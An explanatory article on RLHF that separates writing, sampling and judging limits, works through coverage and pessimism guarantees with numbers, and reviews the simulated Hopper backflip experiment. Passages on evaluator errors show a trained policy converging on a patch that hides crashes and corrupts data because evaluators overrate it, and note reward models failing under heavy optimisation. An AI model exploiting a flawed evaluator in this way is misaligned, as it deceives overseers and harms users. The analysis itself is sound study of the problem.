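# Sampled responses, human demonstrations and human judgement: what limits a model trained on preference data

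## What people write, what the model samples and what people can judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between responses. A model fresh from pre-training continues text like the documents it learned from, including the false and abusive ones. Developers want better answers, but they can rarely write a rule that separates good answers from bad ones. People can often tell the two apart when they see them, and RLHF turns their choices into a training signal. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes it as the dominant technique for doing this.

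There is a mistake in one step of the argument that a model trained on people's preferences can't be better than those people. The argument has respectable theory behind it, and finding the mistake requires keeping track of who wrote which text.

### Who produces the text at each stage

OpenAI's InstructGPT models are a convenient example because the paper about them, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is explicit about its data. It describes a team of 40 contractors who did two quite different jobs.

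The contractors' first job was to write responses to prompts. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. A response that a person writes for a model to imitate is a demonstration, and the person is a demonstrator. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts, and people wrote every response in it.

In the second job, people judged responses that the model had written. OpenAI took a larger set of about 33,000 prompts and sampled several responses to each. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the policy is the model itself. The sampling policy, $\mu$, is whatever produced the responses for comparison. For InstructGPT, most of these responses came from the supervised models, and some came from models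 already trained with reinforcement learning.

The contractors then ranked these responses. An evaluator is the person or model that makes such judgements, and a comparison is a label that marks which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A ranking of K responses breaks down into K(K−1)/2 comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) point out in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that OpenAI used the rankings this way. The evaluators add no response text to the data, though they often write the prompts. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's models and pick one of two responses at every turn. Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* (2023) wrote a prompt and then chose between responses from two variants of the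 model.

Next the developers train a reward model, a network that scores responses, to give higher scores to the responses evaluators preferred than to those they rejected. In the last stage, the model being trained (the policy) generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so people neither wrote nor judged the responses. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but the responses being compared still come from the same source.

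Demonstrations thus enter at only one stage, and that stage is optional; Bai and colleagues skipped it. They started with a model that behaved roughly like a plain language model prompted with sample dialogues, then trained it using only reinforcement learning.

Developers can also repeat the cycle of sampling, comparison and training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, in which developers collect more during training. Anthropic's helpfulness data illustrates the difference. About 44,000 comparisons used responses from the starting model. Another 52,000 used best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses (usually 16 here) and keeps the one that an earlier reward model scored highest. A final 22,000 used models trained with reinforcement learning, which the team replaced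 roughly every week for five weeks. Although the pool of crowdworkers shifted somewhat over the project, their ability to write presumably changed little in those five weeks, while the responses they compared changed a good deal.

### From choices to rewards

To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption about how choices depend on quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response $a$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,a)$ and makes the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ depend on the difference in reward:

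$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a chance of about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The assumption can hold well on responses that resemble the training data. The reward models that Bai and colleagues trained on helpfulness data predicted with very little error how often crowdworkers would prefer one response to another, but Bai and colleagues also found serious failures once optimisation pushed towards much higher scores.

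The predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change them. Nobody can tell from comparisons alone whether two responses are both excellent or both terrible.

The reward in the formula is the evaluator's reward, which is how good the evaluator's choices imply a response is. True value is how good the response is by the standard one cares about, such as whether a medical answer is correct. Evaluator competence is how well the evaluator's reward tracks true value on the responses being compared. The formula has no term for who wrote $a$ or $b$, so it treats a sonnet by a poet and a sonnet by a language model the same way.

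### Coverage, comparator policies and pessimism

A reward model is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on. The theory of offline reinforcement learning, which concerns learning from a fixed dataset, has terms for this. Jiang and Xie (2025) give a readable survey of the theory in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*.

Coverage is how often the responses that a given policy would produce turn up in the data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it for a policy $\pi$ with a coverage coefficient:

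$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\right]$$

The coefficient is the probability of a response under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\mu$, averaged over $\pi$'s responses to the prompts. Its lowest possible value is 1, which it takes when the two policies are identical. If $\pi$ favours responses that $\mu$ hardly ever produces, the coefficient is very large, and the comparisons are a poor guide to how well $\pi$ would do.

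A comparator policy is the benchmark in a guarantee, and it can be any policy one would like to match. The guarantee is that, given enough data, the trained policy's expected reward will be at most slightly below the comparator's.

Pessimism is a way of getting such guarantees from patchy data. Suppose a dataset records thousands of trials of one option with good results, and three trials of another with slightly better results. Choosing the option with the higher average means relying on only three trials. A pessimistic algorithm scores each option at the low end of its confidence interval, so the barely tested option ranks lower. The algorithm may miss an excellent option, but it will rarely choose a bad one because of luck in a small sample. In RLHF the options are responses, and pessimism means scoring a response by a low estimate of its reward when the data contains few responses like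 it.

Pessimism considerably weakens the theory's requirement on the data, which would otherwise generally have to cover every policy that training might arrive at. The data need only cover the policy that the trained one is compared against, so the trained policy is competitive with the best policy that the data covers sufficiently. The penalty in everyday RLHF for drifting from the starting model has a similar purpose, but Huang and colleagues show that the standard penalty is too weak to guarantee that result, and they propose a stronger one.

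### The mistaken inference

The argument that RLHF cannot take a model past people runs as follows.

1. Pessimistic training on a fixed dataset competes only with policies that the dataset covers.
2. The dataset consists of human feedback.
3. So the trained model cannot exceed what people are able to demonstrate.

The first statement describes the guarantee fairly. The second is true of the labels but not the responses, and coverage depends on the responses. The denominator in the coefficient is $\mu(a\mid x)$, the probability that the sampling policy produces a response, which doesn't depend on who compares the responses afterwards. In the ordinary pipeline $\mu$ is a model, so the first statement implies that training competes with the best policy that the model's own samples cover. The third statement also requires that those samples contain nothing better than people can write, and the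 argument gives no reason to believe this.

The conclusion is also stronger than the guarantee supports. The guarantee only limits how far a policy can fall short of its comparator. The policy might still do better than every well-covered comparator, for instance because the reward model happens to score some unfamiliar responses correctly, but developers have no assurance that it will. A policy that reliably gives the kind of response the sampling policy $\mu$ gives only occasionally can also be much better than $\mu$ and still have tolerable coverage, so competing with covered policies doesn't mean settling for $\mu$'s typical output.

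Human demonstrations can still indirectly limit a model trained on preference data. The sampling policy $\mu$ is often a model that learned from demonstrations, so weak demonstrations could mean that it rarely produces good responses. The size of this effect is an empirical question. Samples vary in quality, so evaluators can favour the better ones, and after a round of training the next samples come from an improved model. In a project like Anthropic's, the model was never trained to imitate contractors' demonstrations.

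### Why people make it

The inference would be nearly sound in imitation learning, where developers record what a person does and the model learns to do the same. The demonstrator is then the sampling policy. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) places imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning on a single scale, measured by the best policy's coverage coefficient, which is closely related to the coefficient above. At a value of 1, the expert collected the data, and the learner aims to do about as well as the expert. As the value rises, the data contains more behaviour that the expert would have avoided. Someone who learned the theory through imitation learning will picture a person producing the data, and the word "human" in RLHF reinforces that picture.

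The other cause is loose wording. Ouyang and colleagues write of fine-tuning GPT-3 on "our human data", meaning demonstrations and rankings together. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, use "human data" for a whole period of AI research and include "expert human examples and preferences" in it. Their essay makes two separate claims about limits. The first is that imitating people probably cannot produce superhuman ability on many important tasks. The second is that an agent that relies on an expert's verdict cannot discover better strategies that are "underappreciated by the human rater". This second limit depends on what the rater can appreciate, which may include a good deal that the rater could never have produced. Silver and Sutton do not confuse the two limits, but a reader who remembers only the phrase "human data" easily could. They also give no experimental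 evidence for the second limit, and how strict it is will vary with the task and the rater.

### Three limits that can bind separately

Every training run has a writing limit (what people can write), a sampling limit (what the model samples) and a judging limit (what evaluators can tell apart).

A model trained only on demonstrations is limited by what people can write. Imitation gives it no signal to prefer a response better than the demonstrator's, even if it would occasionally sample one and any evaluator would recognise it. This is a standard motivation for RLHF. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends RLHF for behaviour that is hard to demonstrate but easy to recognise, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) adds that annotators can judge responses that are better than those they can write.

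Sampling can limit the model even where people both write and judge well. If a competent person could answer a prompt superbly but the model always gets it wrong, every comparison is between two bad responses. Evaluators can keep ranking the less bad response above the worse one, but the superb answer will not appear in the data. (A language model gives almost any string some tiny probability, so "always" here means in any dataset a developer could afford.) This is the reverse of the original worry, because people can do the task but the model cannot learn it from their comparisons, since it never produces a good answer. Either someone has to write the answer for the model, or the developers have to find a sampling policy that produces it.

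Bai and colleagues report something similar in their reward models. One test item, written entirely by people, asks how the American presidential election works. The better response is an admission of ignorance. The worse one is fluent and detailed but contains several errors, such as giving the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win. The reward model strongly preferred the worse response, though this item was the worst of a few outliers on a test where the model was right 86% of the time. Bai and colleagues suggest that the human-written response was unlike the reward model's training data, in which every response came from a model. That is plausible but unproven, since crowdworkers who rewarded confident prose without checking it could have taught the model the same mistake.

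The team did not expect its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Human judgement was the only limit here, since anyone can write an answer without a dead link and the models must have sampled plenty of such answers. The workers could have found the fault by clicking the links, so they lacked effort more than ability. But the reward model learns from their choices whatever the reason for them.

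*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, accordingly lists annotator mistakes and shifts in the model's responses as different problems with different remedies. For drifting labels it suggests calibration tasks and audits. For unfamiliar responses it suggests collecting new data, which would not have helped with the dead links. *Llama 2* reports that Meta also collected new data, gathering comparisons on the latest model before each new round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on a new kind of output.

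Evaluators may also have no settled judgement to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotations record no real opinion, or one that the annotator made up on the spot. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. People disagree about what is harmful or have never made up their minds, so the share may well be smaller for questions with a plainly right or wrong answer.

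## One prompt worked through with numbers

The argument that people's writing limits RLHF rests on guarantees about pessimistic training. Three papers prove the main guarantees for comparison data. In all three, the responses come from models or from unspecified distributions, and the evaluator's reward is treated as the true reward.

### Where the responses and the labels come from

Zhu and colleagues model their data on InstructGPT's, in which a human labeller ranks K responses from existing models. The probability of each ranking follows the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from two responses to several. They call the reward in that model the "ground-truth reward provided by a human", and judge a trained policy by how far its score on that reward falls below the best possible score.

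Huang and colleagues use a simpler setup, in which one reference policy, typically a model after supervised fine-tuning, produces two independent responses to each prompt, and a Bradley-Terry label records which is better. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows the two responses to come from any two distributions, which could include the annotators' own writing.

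Taking the evaluator's reward as the truth is reasonable when the question is how many comparisons it takes to recover that reward. But the theory then cannot represent an evaluator who is wrong.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is linear, $r_\theta(x,a)=\theta^\top\phi(x,a)$. Here $\phi(x,a)$ is a list of $d$ numbers that describes the response, usually taken from a pre-trained model with its last layer removed, and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ unknown weights.

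1. Find the weights $\hat\theta$ that make the recorded choices most probable. This is plain maximum likelihood.
2. Work out which weights the data pins down. For each comparison, take the difference $z_i$ between the two responses' features, and compute $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$. This matrix is large in directions in which the compared responses often differed.
3. Collect every $\theta$ that lies close enough to $\hat\theta$, where $\Sigma$ determines how much a difference in each direction counts. The true weights lie in this confidence set with high probability, and the set is narrow where the data is plentiful and wide where it is thin.
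4. Give each policy the lowest expected reward that any $\theta$ in the set would assign to it.
5. Return the policy whose lowest score is highest.

Comparisons only reveal differences, so the fourth step scores responses relative to a reference point $v$. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature list in the data. If the comparisons inform every relevant direction, the bound on the loss is

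$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{c}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\cdot\;\Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^\star(x))]-v\big)\Big\|$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and $\gamma$ shrinks quickly as the possible range of rewards grows. The square root falls as the number of comparisons $n$ rises. The factor after it measures how well the data covers the comparator $\pi^\star$, and no other policy's coverage appears. The comparator here is the best policy, but the bound holds for any other policy put in its place. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

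They built a small example with four options to show why steps 2 to 5 are needed.

| Option | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1, all against option 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 against option 1, one against option 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one, against option 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

Option 3 is better than option 2, but Bradley-Terry choices are noisy, and option 2 wins their single comparison about 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight and usually chooses option 1 or option 2, both of which are at least 1 worse than option 4. More comparisons of options 1 and 2 don't help, because both have the first feature, so comparing them gives no information about that feature's weight. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however large $n$ becomes.

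The pessimistic version does much better. Only one comparison gives it information about the first feature, so the confidence set still includes weights that make options 1 and 2 terrible. Option 4 has only the second feature, which is what separates option 1 from option 2, and the data contains $n-1$ comparisons of those two options. The loss therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

The data covers option 4 even though nobody compared it with anything. If rewards are linear in known features, even a response that the sampling policy never produced can be well covered. That would loosen the sampling limit as well as the writing limit. There is much less reason to rely on this for language models. Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards contains an error term that doesn't vanish with more data, and they acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural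 networks.

### Guarantees for larger models

Zhan and colleagues drop the linear assumption and allow any class of reward functions that contains the true one. They keep every function that explains the recorded choices almost as well as the best-fitting one. For each policy, they find the function under which it compares worst with a reference source of responses, then choose the policy that does best in this worst-case comparison. If the reference is one of the sources of the data, the chosen policy should be at least as good as that source. The search is computationally hard, though they describe an approximation.

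They also show that the dependence on the sampling policy is unavoidable. Let $C$ be the largest ratio of the comparator's probability for a response to the sampling policy's. In the worst case, with plenty of data, no algorithm's loss can shrink faster than roughly $\sqrt{(C-1)/n}$. Extra assumptions about the reward might avoid this limit.

Huang and colleagues designed $\chi$PO for practical use. It changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons. DPO's implied reward for a response depends on $\log z$, where $z$ is the trained policy's probability for the response divided by the reference policy's. $\chi$PO uses $z+\log z$ instead. If the reference policy gives a response once in a hundred times and the trained policy always gives it, then $z=100$, so $\log z$ is about 4.6 and $z+\log z$ is about 104.6. Moving the policy that far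 therefore takes much stronger evidence under $\chi$PO.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, and with the strength of the penalty tuned to the comparator, the result satisfies

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^\star)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$J$ is the expected value of the evaluator's reward, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, and $C(\pi^\star)$ is the comparator's coverage coefficient. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training chooses among, which must include the ideal policy for the penalised objective. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, $V_{\max}$ bounds the reward differences that the candidate policies imply, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. If the comparator's coefficient is 100 times as large, the same bound requires 100 times as many comparisons. Huang and colleagues regard the exponential factor as intrinsic to the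 Bradley-Terry model. When one response nearly always beats another, it is hard to infer from the choices how much better it is.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that plain estimates are enough, without pessimism, if the goal itself includes the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, who measure success by reward alone. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy for the penalised goal can't give a response more than $e^\eta$ times its reference probability, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. Raising a one-in-a-hundred response to near certainty therefore takes an $\eta$ of at least about 4.6. Wu and colleagues still need the data to cover one policy, so their result also depends on the sampling policy.

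### Four answers to one question

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A user asks why a program keeps crashing. There are four possible answers, each treated as a single response.

| Answer | True value | Sampling policy | Annotators' own writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: general advice that changes nothing | 0 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| B: a workaround that stops most crashes | 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
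| C: a correct diagnosis and fix | 2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| D: a patch that hides the crash and corrupts data | −1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The annotators' answers are better than the model's on average, with a mean true value of 0.3 compared with 0.1. A model that imitated the annotators perfectly would average 0.3, and one that always gave their best answer would score 1.

The policy "always C" scores 2. Its coverage coefficient is 1/0.01, or 100, under the sampling policy, and 1/0, or infinity, under the annotators' writing. Jiang and Xie note that coverage can fail in this way whenever the policy that collected the data isn't random enough. A guarantee based on demonstrations therefore wouldn't apply to C, while one based on samples from the model does, though it requires a lot of data.

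Suppose the developers collect 10,000 pairs of responses to this prompt. In about 8,000 of them both responses are the same, so the developers learn nothing from them. About 1,602 pairs contain A and B. About 198 contain C and a different response (178 with A, 18 with B and 2 with D).

Eighteen comparisons are a thin basis for deciding that C beats B. If the evaluator's rewards equal the true values, C wins each of those comparisons with probability 73%. On their own they would put C's lead over B at about 1, with a standard error of 0.53, which isn't convincing. But the reward model also learns from how often C and B each beat A. Putting all the comparisons together reduces the standard error to about 0.22. (These figures use the standard large-sample approximation and assume that every count comes out at its average.)

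A pessimistic rule might score each answer two standard errors below its estimated lead over A. B then scores 0.89 and C scores 1.58, so the trained model always gives C, an answer that no annotator would have written. With fewer than about 1,000 pairs, the same rule would choose B, because C's estimated lead would be too uncertain.

The formal bound is far more conservative. Shifting the values to start at 0 gives $R_{\max}=3$, and $V_{\max}=6$ is a valid choice. With 10,000 pairs, and the hidden constant and the logarithm both set to 1, the $\chi$PO bound on the loss is about 242. The largest possible loss in this example is 3, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing it to 0.5 would take more than two billion pairs. The theory is useful here for showing what the loss depends on, but not for deciding how many labels to buy.

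If the sampling policy instead gives C once in a million times, with A taking up the difference, the coefficient for "always C" rises to 1,000,000. That is still finite, but 10,000 pairs have only about a 2% chance of containing C at all, and collecting 198 useful comparisons would take about 99 million pairs. The pessimistic rule therefore chooses B, the annotators' best answer, even though the evaluator would recognise C as better. This dataset can't fix that, but sampling again from an improved model might produce C more often. Jiang and Xie warn against treating factors like this coefficient as mere constants, and in this example its size determines whether the rule chooses B or C.

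Huang and colleagues analyse a similar case. In a dataset of $n$ pairs, a safe response worth 0.5 makes up half of the samples. Two other responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have a probability of $1/(2n)$. Roughly one large dataset in seven contains neither of these rare responses. The reward model then has no evidence about which is better and may rank them the wrong way round. No algorithm can reliably match the good rare response, whose coefficient is $2n$, but matching the safe one, whose coefficient is 2, is realistic. $\chi$PO comes close. DPO puts far too much probability on the worthless response if its penalty is weak, and stays too near the reference policy if the penalty is strong.

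One in a million is a plausible figure because whole responses are long. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a comparator gives each of 200 tokens a probability just 5% higher than the sampling policy does, the ratio for the whole response is about 17,000. Zhan and colleagues prove that this ratio can grow exponentially with length, and that good coverage at every step isn't enough in general when people judge whole sequences. But a correct fix can be worded in many ways. A reward model that treats these wordings alike can learn about one from comparisons of another, so ratios for exact wordings probably overstate the problem.

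### What best-of-N adds

Best-of-N sampling makes the guarantee easier to picture. Write $\pi_N$ for the policy that draws $N$ responses from $\mu$ and keeps the highest scorer. It can only return a response $a$ if at least one of the draws is $a$, so

$$\pi_N(a\mid x)\;\le\;1-\big(1-\mu(a\mid x)\big)^N\;\le\;N\,\mu(a\mid x)$$

No response becomes more than $N$ times as likely as it was, whatever the scoring rule. The coverage coefficient is an average of these ratios, so it is also at most $N$.

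Best-of-N is therefore always a reasonably well-covered comparator. With enough comparisons, the trained policy should do nearly as well as an evaluator who reads $N$ of the model's answers and keeps the one they like best. The number of comparisons needed grows at most in proportion to $N$, and none of this depends on what answers the evaluator could have written.

In the crash example, if each draw has a 1% chance of being C, a set of 100 draws contains C with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 0.63. An accurate evaluator picks C whenever it appears and can nearly always pick B when it doesn't, so the mean true value of the chosen response is 1.63. If the chance of C is one in a million per draw, about one in 10,000 sets of 100 draws contains it.

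### When the evaluator is wrong

So far the evaluator's reward has matched the true value. Suppose instead that one evaluator tries the fixes in B and C for a minute each, sees the crash stop both times, and scores both answers at 1. Another evaluator mistakes D's patch for the most thorough solution and scores it at 3, but judges the other answers correctly. The table gives the mean true value resulting from each evaluator's choices, with C back at 1%.

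| Evaluator | Best of 16 | Best of 100 | Pessimistic training, 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.96 | 1.63 | 2 |
| Cannot tell C from B | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Scores D at 3 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −1 |

If the evaluator can't tell C from B, the model stays at 1. The pessimistic rule prefers B because the two have the same estimated reward and B has more data behind it. More comparisons would narrow the gap between their scores but give no reason to rank C above B. The model's result of 1 is still well above the annotators' average of 0.3 and equals the best answer they can write.

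The evaluator who overrates D does real damage. D appears in the samples exactly as often as C, so both have a coefficient of 100, and pessimism gives no more reason to reject one than the other. Any rule that accepts enough uncertainty to allow C will also allow D. Measured by the evaluator's reward, the outcome is a complete success, because the trained model always gives the highest-scoring answer.

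More data can worsen the result. With 500 pairs, about nine of which compare D with A, the earlier rule scores D below B and the model's true value is 1, though the approximation is crude with so few comparisons. With 10,000 pairs, the uncertainty is smaller, D scores highest, and the true value falls to −1. In best-of-N, drawing more samples can also worsen the result. Taking the best of 16 is much better than taking a single sample, which is worth 0.1 on average, but taking the best of 100 is worse than a single sample because D is usually among the draws.

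The annotators never write D either, so a model confined to their demonstrations would miss the correct fix but also avoid the harmful patch. If evaluators compare samples from a model instead, both responses can appear, and only their judgement separates C from D.

### Splitting the loss

A little algebra separates a shortage of data from errors of judgement. The split below is an illustration and not a published theorem. Let $J_V(\pi)$ be a policy's expected true value and $J_r(\pi)$ its expected evaluator's reward. Adding and subtracting the evaluator's reward for both policies gives

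$$
\begin{aligned}
J_V(\pi^\star)-J_V(\hat\pi)\;=\;&\underbrace{J_r(\pi^\star)-J_r(\hat\pi)}_{\text{coverage term}}\\
&+\underbrace{J_V(\pi^\star)-J_r(\pi^\star)}_{\text{comparator underrated}}\\
&+\underbrace{J_r(\hat\pi)-J_V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{trained policy overrated}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The guarantees above bound the coverage term, and that bound shrinks as comparisons accumulate. They don't bound the two judgement terms, which depend on what the evaluator thinks of the responses, not on how many comparisons the evaluator makes. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the total unchanged, as it should, but the split assumes that reward and true value use the same scale, which comparisons alone can't establish.

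With "always C" as the comparator, the example works out as follows.

| Evaluator and data | Coverage term | C underrated | Trained policy overrated | Loss in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, 10,000 pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cannot tell C from B, 10,000 pairs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scores D at 3, 500 pairs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Scores D at 3, 10,000 pairs | −1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The coverage term in the last row is negative because the trained policy beats the comparator on the evaluator's reward. Moving from 500 pairs to 10,000 lowered that term by 2 and raised the overrating by 4.

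The evaluator who overrates D can look reliable despite an error this large, because they are wrong about only 1% of the model's responses and their root-mean-square error across all responses is only 0.4. A step in Huang and colleagues' proof explains the jump to 4. When a policy moves away from the sampling policy, the error in a reward model can grow by a factor of roughly the square root of the coverage coefficient. They apply this to errors from limited data, but the same inequality holds for the evaluator's own errors. For "always D" it allows growth by a factor of $\sqrt{100}=10$, which is exactly the increase from 0.4 to 4.

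An audit of random training pairs would probably miss the problem, since only about 198 of the 10,000 pairs compare D with another answer. Checking evaluators on the trained model's responses would be a much better test than checking them on the original samples, because in this example every response from the trained model would be D. We would need experiments to find out how often real evaluators make mistakes like this.

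## The simulated backflip: a behaviour people could judge but not demonstrate

The idea that people can judge what they can't do is older than RLHF for language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) sought a method for tasks where people can "only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Their experiments are too small and too old to tell us much about current systems, but the argument that a model isn't limited to what people can demonstrate largely comes from this project, which also ran into the limits of what people can judge.

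Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had made the argument on a smaller scale in *APRIL*. They considered swarms of robots, for which an expert can hardly write a reward function or demonstrate the right behaviour but can often rank what the robots do. Their method learned competent policies for two small test problems from a couple of dozen rankings. Christiano and colleagues describe their main contribution as scaling this approach to deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network and the tasks are much harder.

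### How the loop works

An agent here is a program that controls a simulated body or plays a game. At each step it receives an observation, such as the body's joint angles or the game's screen, and chooses an action. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in the simulation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour. A person marks one clip as better, calls a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair.
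3. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to predict the person's choices. It is an early version of the reward model.

The predictor uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with one addition. It gives a reward $\hat r$ to every step, and a clip's reward is the sum over its steps. For clips $c^1$ and $c^2$,

$$P(c^1 \succ c^2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)\Big)$$

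where $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$. The person judges a whole clip, but the agent gets a reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues also assume that the person answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make slips when one clip is far better than the other.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes training several predictors, usually three, and showing the person the pairs on which the predictors disagree most. The disagreement only determines which question to ask next. It doesn't lower any scores, as it would in pessimistic training. The rule was crude, and on some tasks choosing pairs at random worked better.

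The first clips come from a randomly initialised network, so they show a body twitching or a game played with random moves. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons use clips from this untrained policy, and the rest use clips from the agent as it learns. Unlike a language model, which learns from human writing, the sampling policy $\mu$ here is not trained on human demonstrations, so the experiment is an unusually clean test of whether the data has to contain what people can do.

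### Nine hundred comparisons

The agent learned to backflip in Hopper, a standard test problem. Gymnasium's *Hopper* documentation describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a single foot. The agent moves the figure by applying torque at three joints.

After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, the Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and do another. According to OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime. The person saw 45 minutes of it, in 1.5-second clips.

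A person could hardly have demonstrated the backflip by controlling the simulated body. In the current version of the Hopper, the agent sets three torques 125 times a second. The 2017 experiments seem to have used longer steps, since a 1.5-second clip contained between 15 and 60 of them, depending on the task. Even so, a person would have had to choose three torques at least ten times a second while the figure balanced on one foot. A gymnast's backflip wouldn't help much either, because it doesn't translate into torques for a body with one leg and no arms. Christiano and colleagues say more generally that behaviour is hard to demonstrate with bodies very unlike ours, though they don't report letting anyone try. Judging the clips doesn't require this skill, because most people know what a backflip looks like.

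People could, however, describe the task in code. The paper says it is unclear how to write a reward function for such behaviours, but OpenAI spent two hours writing one for comparison. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that increases with the torso's height, the power at the joints and the speed of backward travel. It has no term for landing. The Hopper learned to flip with this reward, but OpenAI judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip trained on comparisons.

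The evidence for the backflip is a set of videos and the researchers' own opinion of them, with no independent score. The result shows that an agent can learn a behaviour from comparisons when the data contains no demonstration of it. Because the researchers gave the feedback themselves, it doesn't show that a non-expert could have taught the backflip.

Later work used much less feedback. *PEBBLE* (2021) reports a Hopper backflip from 50 human comparisons. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports a double backflip from 300. An agent failed to learn the double backflip when its reward model scored each moment separately. A single moment doesn't show how many times the body has already turned.

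In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) have since trained a drone in simulation on comparisons and flown the resulting manoeuvres on a real 220-gram quadrotor. They found that hand-written rewards agreed with human judgement only 60.7% of the time, when choosing between two clips at random would give about 50%. Their method reached 88.4% of the performance of an agent trained directly on a hand-written reward, but performance was measured with the hand-written reward, so that figure is weak evidence of how much people would like the flying. They argue that comparisons separate the quality of the policy from the skill of whoever gives the feedback, which is true of flying skill, but the policy still depends on how well that person judges.

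### Human labels and perfect labels

For tasks with a known reward, Christiano and colleagues could measure how much performance they lost by using human judgement. They hid the true reward from the agent and collected comparisons of clips from contractors, who usually took three to five seconds over each comparison. They then repeated the training with synthetic labels from software that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

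On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Depending on the task, a human label was between half as useful and just as useful as a synthetic one, except on the Ant, a simulated walking robot, where human labels did clearly better. Contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the Ant stood upright, and this helped more than the similar bonus in the true reward.

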